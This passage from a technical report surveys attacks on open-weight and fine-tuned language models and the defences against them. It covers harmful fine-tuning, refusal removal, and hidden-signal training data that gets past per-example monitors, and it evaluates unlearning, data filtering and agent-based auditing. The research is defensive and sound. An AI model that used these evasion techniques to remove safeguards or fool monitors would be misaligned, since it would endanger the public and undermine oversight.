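Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used standard version made the attacks more reliable, as did a minor change to the settings. The format of the questions also affected the results. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The score in the standard format had understated how much knowledge the model still had.

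Averaging results across attacks can also make a broken defence look strong. The TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks. Twenty of them were variations on the same method with the same data, and only two were of a type that broke the defence. If two of 28 attacks succeed completely and the rest fail, the mean success rate is about 7%, even though the defence has failed. Hossain and colleagues' averages have a milder form of this problem, because three of their malicious attacks are kinds of jailbreak-tuning.

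A narrow set of tests can also miss damage from the defence. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR defence cut a model's score on school mathematics problems from 74% to below 5%. One version also complied with 58% of requests on a general test of harmful questions, up from 22% before the defence, so it had become less safe in areas the developers weren't trying to protect.

These problems help explain why outside testers get worse results than developers do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that research on defences often claims resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testing has confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a step usually involves several examples. TAR allows a fairer comparison because both figures are in steps. Its developers claimed resistance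 for up to 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues broke it with runs of 1,000. Even real resistance to thousands of steps might not deter anyone, because an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Using tampering to find what prompts miss

Tampering tests can also help developers who never intend to release their weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares these tests to testing a building under loads heavier than it will ever carry. A prompt-based test finds only the failures its prompts trigger, so the model's worst possible behaviour may be much worse than anything the test finds.

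One study used five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge (called unlearning). The original model answered 70% of the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark correctly. The most successful unlearning method lowered this to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, which by itself would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

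On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also matched or beat private prompt attacks from AISI, which most of the research team hadn't seen, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract, though not a firm upper limit.

Fine-tuning on biology papers probably exposes knowledge the model already had instead of teaching it new facts, because so little training is needed. Che and colleagues used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight unlearning methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. Qi and colleagues had already tested this more directly by fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain the missing knowledge. If the model recovers anyway, it must have had the knowledge already. A hundred harmless examples largely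 restored the behaviour that RepNoise was supposed to have removed, and TAR's biology knowledge returned after training on material its developers had chosen as safe to keep.

The evidence is weaker for refusals than for unlearning. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but with so few models they found no clear sign that the success of one predicted the success of the other. All the models in both experiments came from the same 8-billion-parameter original. For a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, a tampering test may overstate the risk. But if tampering brings out an ability that months of prompting did not, the provider should assume that the ability is still there and keep its guard models in place.

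## Safeguards trained into open weights

A short run of fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusal training, so researchers have looked for ways to train longer-lasting safeguards into open-weight models. Most of these methods try to make a finished model hard to change. Others try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, and so far they have held up much better.

Some notation makes the methods easier to compare. Let $\ell(\theta; y)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a text $y$, a number that is high when the model finds the text improbable. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. Let $y^-$ be a harmful answer, $y^+$ a refusal, and $y^r$ ordinary text that the model should go on handling well. In the notation of Kuo and colleagues, slightly simplified, two of the best-known defences both minimise a sum of the form

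$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how vulnerable the model is to tampering, and the second measures how much usefulness it has lost. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight given to usefulness.

### Simulating the attack during training

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rehearses the attack in advance. In each round, the training software makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, and measures how readily it now complies. The software then adjusts the original weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would comply less. In symbols,

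$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\right]$$

where $a$ is a simulated attack drawn from a set $A$, $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after that attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy prefers $y^-$ to $y^+$. To preserve usefulness, TAR also penalises a higher loss on ordinary text and any drift of the model's activations away from their original values.

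TAR is slow because every training round includes a small simulated attack. Kuo and colleagues ran 750 rounds with 4 to 16 attack steps in each, or 3,000 to 12,000 simulated steps on top of the defensive training. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparisons, calling it compute-intensive and delicate. The simulated attacks are also much shorter than real ones. A model that stays safe after 16 harmful steps may still become unsafe after several hundred, and Qi and colleagues broke TAR with attacks of 1,000 steps.

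Hossain and colleagues tested the copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers had published. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, the clearest improvement among the five published defended models in their study. But before any tampering, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Part of this fall was due to formatting, because in 22% of its responses the model wrote out an answer without the letter that the test's software looks for. When a language model graded the same responses by their content, the score rose to 0.24. Formatting therefore explains six to eight points of the 27-point fall, depending on which of the team's estimates one uses, and the rest is lost ability. TAR's developers reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, an easier test.

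The lost ability makes TAR's safety score hard to interpret, because a model that has become worse at answering anything also looks safer on this score. The smaller of the study's two graders gave the TAR model an average harmfulness of 0.41 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

Booster, a cheaper relative of TAR, shortens the rehearsal to a single step. It minimises

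$$\ell(\theta; y^+) + \lambda\left[\ell(\theta; y^-) - \ell\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{g^-}{\|g^-\|};\, y^-\right)\right]$$

where $g^-$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step. The part in square brackets is the progress an attacker would make in that one step, so Booster looks for weights from which harmful training starts slowly. In the opposite direction, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales the rehearsals up.

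### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM lets an attacker train the model but tries to make the training ruin it. The method compares two gradients: $g^-$, for harmful answers, and $g^r$, for ordinary text. Each points in the direction in which a change to the weights would raise that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM minimises the cosine of the angle between them,

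$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}(\theta) = \cos(g^-, g^r) = \frac{g^- \cdot g^r}{\|g^-\|\,\|g^r\|}$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the cosine is negative, a step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its ordinary answers worse. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers directly. To keep the model stable and useful it trains on refusals, which its developers found worked better than training on ordinary text.

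For example, suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8. A harmful training step of size 0.1 changes the weights by $-0.1\,g^-$. To a first approximation, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by

$$g^r \cdot (-0.1\,g^-) = -0.1 \times (-0.8) = +0.08$$

while the loss on harmful answers falls by about 0.1. In a model with a cosine of +0.8, the same step would have lowered the ordinary loss by 0.08, and the attacker would have improved both abilities at once.

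This calculation ignores the curvature of the loss. The second-order term is $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.1^2 \times \kappa = 0.005\,\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss in the direction of the step. A curvature of 1 adds a negligible 0.005, but a curvature of 50 adds 0.25, which is three times the first-order damage. A negative curvature reduces the damage.

The gradients also change as the weights move. SEAM's training shapes the angle between the two gradients near the released weights, but a long attack may reach a region where they no longer conflict, so multiplying 0.08 by 1,000 doesn't predict the damage from 1,000 steps. Harmful examples unlike those used in training may have gradients that never conflicted. A cosine of −0.8 also leaves some directions in which both losses fall, which only a cosine of exactly −1 would rule out.

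In tests by Kuo and colleagues, SEAM moderately reduced the usefulness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 63% on MMLU instead of 68% and wrongly refused 2.6% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%. After harmful fine-tuning, the defended model gave harmful answers to about 73% of requests, compared with 77% for the undefended one. SEAM is meant to make such fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities, but this test measured only whether the answers were harmful.

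### Disrupting harmful activations

Circuit breakers work on the model's activations. Their developers wanted to interrupt harmful answers however the request was worded, and later tests found that the technique also gave some protection against tampering. The training software records the activations $h_{\theta_0}$ that the original model produces and then trains small sets of added weights at several layers. A common form of the objective is

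$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}}(\theta) = \max\left(0, \cos\left(h_\theta(y^-), h_{\theta_0}(y^-)\right)\right) + \lambda\,\|h_\theta(y^r) - h_{\theta_0}(y^r)\|$$

The first term falls to zero when the activations for harmful text are at a right angle to their old values, so that later layers can no longer use the information in them. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text unchanged. This method takes far less computing than TAR because it does not simulate fine-tuning.

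A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's activations in ways that would normally produce harmful output and trains the model to behave well anyway. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) extends circuit breaking by training the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text further apart.

These defences preserve general ability better than TAR does, but they don't stop a determined attacker. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a published CRL model kept its MMLU-Pro score of about 0.45. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, so the defence could help an organisation customise a model without accidentally weakening its safeguards. After malicious tampering, both models averaged 0.85.

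Circuit breaking did worse at suppressing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* applied it to hazardous biology and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopaedia text. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back.

### Seven defences at full attack strength

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, including Booster, CRL and TAR, using the settings from the original papers. This matters because a single published model may not show a defence at its best. They applied each defence to three models with 8 billion parameters each and attacked the resulting 21 models in the same way as the undefended ones.

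None of the seven safeguards withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four of them, including Booster and CRL, left average harmfulness on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct within 0.04 of the undefended score. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to between 0.07 and 0.09, worse than guessing, yet harmfulness after tampering still averaged at least 0.70. The drop in scores may be a poor measure of the defences themselves. CTRL works by rewriting its training data, and when the researchers trained a model on the same sources without the rewriting, it scored just as badly. T-Vaccine's developers had measured usefulness only after customers' fine-tuning, so they may not have intended the model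 to work well before that stage.

Since several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, the team also tried an attack limited to 64 training steps on data with only 2% harmful examples. They tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against it, then searched again for the strongest attack within the same limits. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. The TAR version cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, all of these tuned models still scored 0.82 or more for harmfulness.

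Tuning also reduced the harm to ordinary abilities in five of six cases, so some published defences could be better than their results at default settings suggest. But only a company running a fine-tuning service can enforce the limits on the weaker attack.

### Removing refusals without training

TAR, Booster and SEAM are all designed against attackers who train the model. Refusal removal edits the weights directly, without following a harmful gradient, so it doesn't trigger the conflict between gradients that SEAM relies on. Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that such editing raised the share of harmful requests that a SEAM model answered from 2% or less to between 73% and 96%, depending on the set of requests. These figures count a request as answered if any of many variants of the edit worked, so a single edit would work on fewer requests.

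TAR resisted better, but it is unclear by how much. The paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another for what appears to be the same test on the same set of requests.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that defences which suppress harmful answers without eliminating the underlying knowledge will remain open to simple attacks. As a partial remedy, they propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea of rehearsal to a different attack. At each training step, the software simulates refusal removal, which gives edited weights $\tilde{\theta}$, and then minimises

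$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}} = -\log \ell(\tilde{\theta}; y^-)$$

so that the edited copy finds harmful answers improbable. A second term trains the unedited model to refuse. Developers can add ART to a model that already has another safeguard. The table shows the results for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters.

| Existing safeguard | Harmful requests answered after refusal removal, without ART | The same, with ART | Harmless requests refused, without ART | The same, with ART |
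|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART alone reduced the success rate of refusal removal from 99% to 65% but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR reduced the success rate of harmful fine-tuning from 77% to 43% and that of refusal removal from 99% to 67%. This was the best overall result in the study, but an attacker with the weights could still get harmful answers to two-thirds of the requests by removing refusals.

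### Unlearning and the return of hidden knowledge

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. Developers take a finished model and train it to do badly on a chosen subject, using text about that subject as $y^-$. The simplest version minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = -\ell(\theta; y^-) + \lambda\,\ell(\theta; y^r)$$

The minus sign reverses normal training, so researchers call this gradient ascent. Because the loss on the unwanted subject has no upper limit, training can keep raising it until the whole model breaks. SEAM and ART instead use $-\log \ell$, which raises the loss more weakly as it grows. Other methods scramble the activations for the subject, and circuit breakers can also serve for unlearning.

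Unlearning takes little compute because it starts from a finished model, and it can look very successful. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the best method reduced a model's score on hazardous biology questions to the level of guessing, but tampering restored most of the lost score. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the best unlearning and fine-tuning methods usually withstand dozens of steps of tampering.

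The likely reason is that training a finished model changes how it uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* cites 2023 research that found fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. A little more training then removes the wrapper. This also explains why training on encyclopaedia articles could restore knowledge of biology that the articles don't contain.

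Refusal training has the same weakness, because refusal is one general habit and every example of compliance, whatever its subject, pushes the weights towards undoing it. If the model never learned a subject, those examples make it willing to answer but don't give it the knowledge to answer usefully. The tamperer has to find the missing facts and train the model on them, and learning one fact about a subject usually doesn't help the model much with the next.

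Some researchers have also tried planting false information so that a tampered model would give wrong answers. The *Deep Ignorance* team had a language model write two sets of incorrect documents about hazardous biology, one subtly wrong and one obviously wrong, and mixed them into the training data. This worked no better than leaving the subject out of the data, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The team suspects that the documents familiarised the models with biological terms, which helped them guess, and that false claims written separately for each document didn't produce a coherent false belief. *Fool's Gold* (2026) also studies deception as a defence against people who remove safeguards.

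*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a method meant to stop a released model from acquiring a particular ability through later training on new data, without reducing its normal usefulness. This is harder than preserving refusals because the attacker's data can look entirely harmless and share no examples with the defender's.

### Leaving the knowledge out

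Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to keep a model from learning something. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full dataset and some on a version filtered to remove biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for information about biological weapons.

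The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 papers on the subject. Any document with at least two of the terms went to the second, a small classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which determined whether the document was removed. The first stage cleared more than 90% of documents, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

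The team tried the filter at two strengths. The stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised material. The weaker version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of documents. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training text.

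The team had difficulty measuring what the models didn't know. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test that never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

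The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. One attack that altered the models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but failed on the second test, so it may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge.

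### What filtering does not stop

A model that lacks certain facts can still use them when somebody supplies them. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new biology questions, each accompanied by a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test because filtering had left their ability to read and reason about biology intact. An attacker could therefore connect such a model to a search engine. The paper points out that the attacker could also search without the model, so the model might add little, although a capable one could still save time in finding and combining material.

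Circuit breaking partly closed this gap. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking failed to answer the questions even when given the summary. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test, because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given.

A company that hosts its own model can benefit from the model's ability to use facts supplied to it. The company could train one model without the hazardous material and give trusted biologists access to a separate database of that material, which the model can consult. A developer who publishes the weights cannot control who supplies such material to the model.

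The team also questioned how much its main result means, because 10,000 steps is not a long attack in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands. The attack's 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the text used to train the model. The researchers think finding good training material would be the more serious obstacle. Building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. They add that nobody knows much about how the effort spent collecting such data affects the result.

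There is also reason for caution about the models, which were less capable than other public models of similar size, handled only text, and had no chatbot training. Multiple-choice questions about facts can't show whether a model could guide someone through practical laboratory work. A different attack might have succeeded where the tested attacks failed.

Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of harm than others. Two other studies from 2025 removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* attributes this difference to the fact that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid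 it.

Later evidence is mixed on how well filtering will work in other models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger language models than in smaller ones. If this trend continues beyond the 1.8 billion parameters they tested, filtering will work even better in larger models. The paper also cites less encouraging evidence from Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

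The most promising new defence combines filtering with unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine, so the model never built up medical knowledge that a later step would have to hide. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one protected by filtering alone before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The method makes the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it is supposed to retain, but this trade-off improved as the models got bigger. However, 1 billion parameters is very small by current standards, and developers can use the method only by training a new model from scratch.

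### Dual-use skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skills are much harder to leave out of training data than facts about pathogens. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the code does, where it could go wrong and how to test a suspicion, and a programmer needs the same skills to fix the flaw. A filter can remove articles about cyberattacks, but it can't remove the material that teaches these skills without making the model a poor programmer. In the earlier example, the publisher left out the detective novel's final chapter, but a good enough reader could still identify the murderer from clues in the other chapters, and removing those clues would ruin the book.

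The Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare measurement of this problem in October 2026, when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the amount of later training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

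Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test, in which a model has to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts scored 90.5%, the released one 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. Removing the security material prevented only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so most of the improvement evidently came from material that Moonshot kept.

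This filtering was weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so its weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining before Moonshot began removing material. Filtering from the start might have achieved more, but it would have meant repeating the most expensive part of training for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and it would still have left in the general programming data.

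Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do in cyberattacks, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test, below the 85.7% scored by another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Maier welcomes the published comparison but says 81% is a high score for a model anyone will be able to download.

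The comparison also leaves out tampering, so it doesn't show how much of the missing 9.5 points fine-tuning would restore. Such an attack would take considerable resources. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect malicious use of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But a group with those resources would have little reason to restore the removed material, since the released model already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

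## Safeguards for a fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without direct access to them. A customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the provider's programming interface. The provider can therefore apply controls before, during and after training.

A fine-tuning service needs safeguards because tampering is cheap. Gomes cites an attack on OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo that took ten examples and cost less than $0.20. He adds that European Commission guidelines place duties only on those who modify a model significantly, and such small changes fall well below that level. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences during training, places the whole responsibility for safety on the provider, whose machines run the tuned model.

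### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

Large providers mostly limit fine-tuning to older or smaller models. OpenAI is closing its self-service platform. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025.

Google still offers its fine-tuning service. Tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. That month's announcements of the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon models don't mention fine-tuning. In mid-2026, Microsoft offered fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

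A provider can limit misuse through its choice of which models to offer for fine-tuning. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, so an attacker would probably gain more by tampering with a recent open-weight model than by fine-tuning GPT-4.1. That would change if a provider let everyone fine-tune its strongest model.

### Controls before and during training

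A provider can vet customers who want to fine-tune a model by using invitations, as Microsoft does, or by requiring a payment history or a stated purpose. Vetting makes throwaway accounts less useful, but it doesn't check the training data. It also can't stop someone who has stolen a trusted account, or an honest customer who weakens the model by accident.

Data screening looks for harmful content in the uploaded examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4-era models, describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The job fails if the data exceeds a severity threshold, which customers can't change. None of the four categories is specifically about cyberattacks.

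Such screening works best when the harm is obvious. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that guard models detected far less harmful content when it was hidden inside otherwise harmless examples. Screening can also block legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complained that the service had rejected clean data as unsafe without explanation, though this is only one customer's account.

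Limits on training restrict how the weights can change. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says the service uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Training two thin matrices, each 16 numbers wide, in place of a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means adjusting $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers instead of about 16.8 million. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can set the number of passes through the data, the size of the added component and a multiplier for the training speed.

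These limits reduce computation, but they don't restrict what the examples teach the model. They are more useful alongside a defence such as Booster, which did better when attacks were short and used little harmful data. A provider can cap the number of training steps directly, but it can limit the share of harmful data only if its screening finds that data.

The provider can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. In a simple version, training minimises

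$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$$

where the first term measures errors on the customer's examples and the second measures errors on harmful requests paired with refusals. A larger $\lambda$ protects refusals better but can make the model worse at the customer's task or too quick to refuse. This method has the advantage that the provider doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful.

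Newer methods change the training more selectively. *Antibody* (2026) aims to weaken the influence of harmful examples on the weights. The defence by An and colleagues works on individual tokens, so it can resist the harmful part of an example while the model still learns from the rest. *Antibody* and *Surgery* both assume that the customer's data mixes harmless and harmful examples, which isn't true of a dataset with no overtly harmful examples.

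### Controls after training

If a tuned model is unsafe, the provider can repair it or withdraw it. Low-rank training is easy to reverse completely because removing $BA$ restores the original weights exactly, but the customer loses everything the model learned during tuning. OpenAI also keeps copies from the last three passes through the data, and an earlier copy may be safer.

Repairing the model while keeping the customer's changes is harder. More refusal training may restore ordinary refusals but miss behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that such behaviour can persist through safety training. *CANARY* (2026) proposes using features of the model's activations to detect contamination and then act on it. There is much less evidence on repair than on detection, so withdrawing a suspect model is the safer choice.

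OpenAI and Microsoft test a tuned model's behaviour before deploying it. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate and self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a fixed limit. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed, which helps honest customers fix their data but also gives attackers some feedback.

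A fixed test can miss harm that appears only under particular conditions. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that many attacked models seemed fairly safe when asked harmful questions directly, but gave harmful answers when the questions were in the form each attack had taught. *CANARY* reports that when only 1–5% of the training data is harmful, the effect may show in the activations but not in the answers.

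Guard models check customers' conversations with the tuned model, so they can catch behaviour that no test triggered. Account monitoring can then connect repeated violations. Since November 2026, Google Cloud has let companies that resell its models attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that Google can act against one person without cutting off a whole project. But if both the question and the answer look ordinary, a guard model has nothing to flag.

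### Harmless examples that teach harm together

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) calls a defence pointwise if it judges each training example or conversation on its own. The paper shows that a customer can get around such defences by giving a hidden meaning to ordinary variations in a model's harmless answers.

A shopkeeper could similarly pass on messages by choosing which of four vases to put in the window. Every vase is ordinary, so an inspector who looks on a single day finds nothing wrong. To discover the code, the inspector would have to compare the vases shown over many days with what the messages were about.

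A little notation shows why a stricter filter doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a filter gives each example $x$ a suspicion score $s(x)$ and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. If an attacker's examples, taken singly, look just like honest ones, then

$$P(s(x) > t \mid \text{attacker}) = P(s(x) > t \mid \text{honest})$$

for every $t$. Lowering the threshold catches more of the attacker's examples but flags the same share of everybody else's. The harmful information is in the relationship between many questions and answers, which training can pick up because it uses the whole dataset.

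Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, after which it correctly answered more than 98% of forbidden multiple-choice questions that hadn't appeared in its training data. They then added two monitors, one for policy violations and one for suspicious exchanges. In the main experiments, 82–100% of the questions still received correct answers that neither monitor blocked. Halawi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that customers could disguise harmful training data by encoding it, but the new monitors blocked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the encoded exchanges.

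Each answer obtained with this method conveyed only a choice among four options, or two bits of information. The team didn't test whether the method could extract long explanations, and they doubt that it is the most practical attack. Still, it shows that better filters for individual examples can't be a complete defence.

Looking at many examples together should help, although Davies and colleagues also found that an attacker can vary the hidden signal to make patterns harder to spot. If the dataset raises a suspicion, such as that a strange phrase acts as a trigger, an inspector can test whether the trained model responds to it. Testing the original model helps too, because behaviour that was already there can't have come from the customer's data.

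### Auditing the data and the model

Egler and colleagues used an AI agent to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, query the original and fine-tuned models, and run tests adapted to what it found. After about 20 turns, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the larger Claude Opus 4 made that model refuse some of the material.

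The researchers tested five benign fine-tuned models and eight attacks that had all got past OpenAI's existing checks. They audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits of attacked models that detected the attack, at two false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
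| A fixed test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The adapted test made the biggest difference, which supports the case for using the data and the model together. Adding more tools didn't always help, because it also led the auditor to give some honest models high scores. In another version, ten agents each audited the data and both models, and a further agent reviewed their work. This version detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, only slightly better than a single agent with the adapted test.

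The false-alarm rates are very uncertain. A rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five honest models. Even if the 100 audits had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Real customers also submit far more varied data than five datasets can represent.

Attackers can also adapt. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their own auditor with misleading training examples but think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that auditors built on leading models reliably caught earlier attacks that used harmless-looking data but almost never caught the new attack it introduces.

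Comparing the two models more systematically may catch changes that an agent doesn't think to look for. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) runs the original and tuned models on a list of tasks and measures how far their next-token probabilities differ. For probabilities $P$ and $Q$, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

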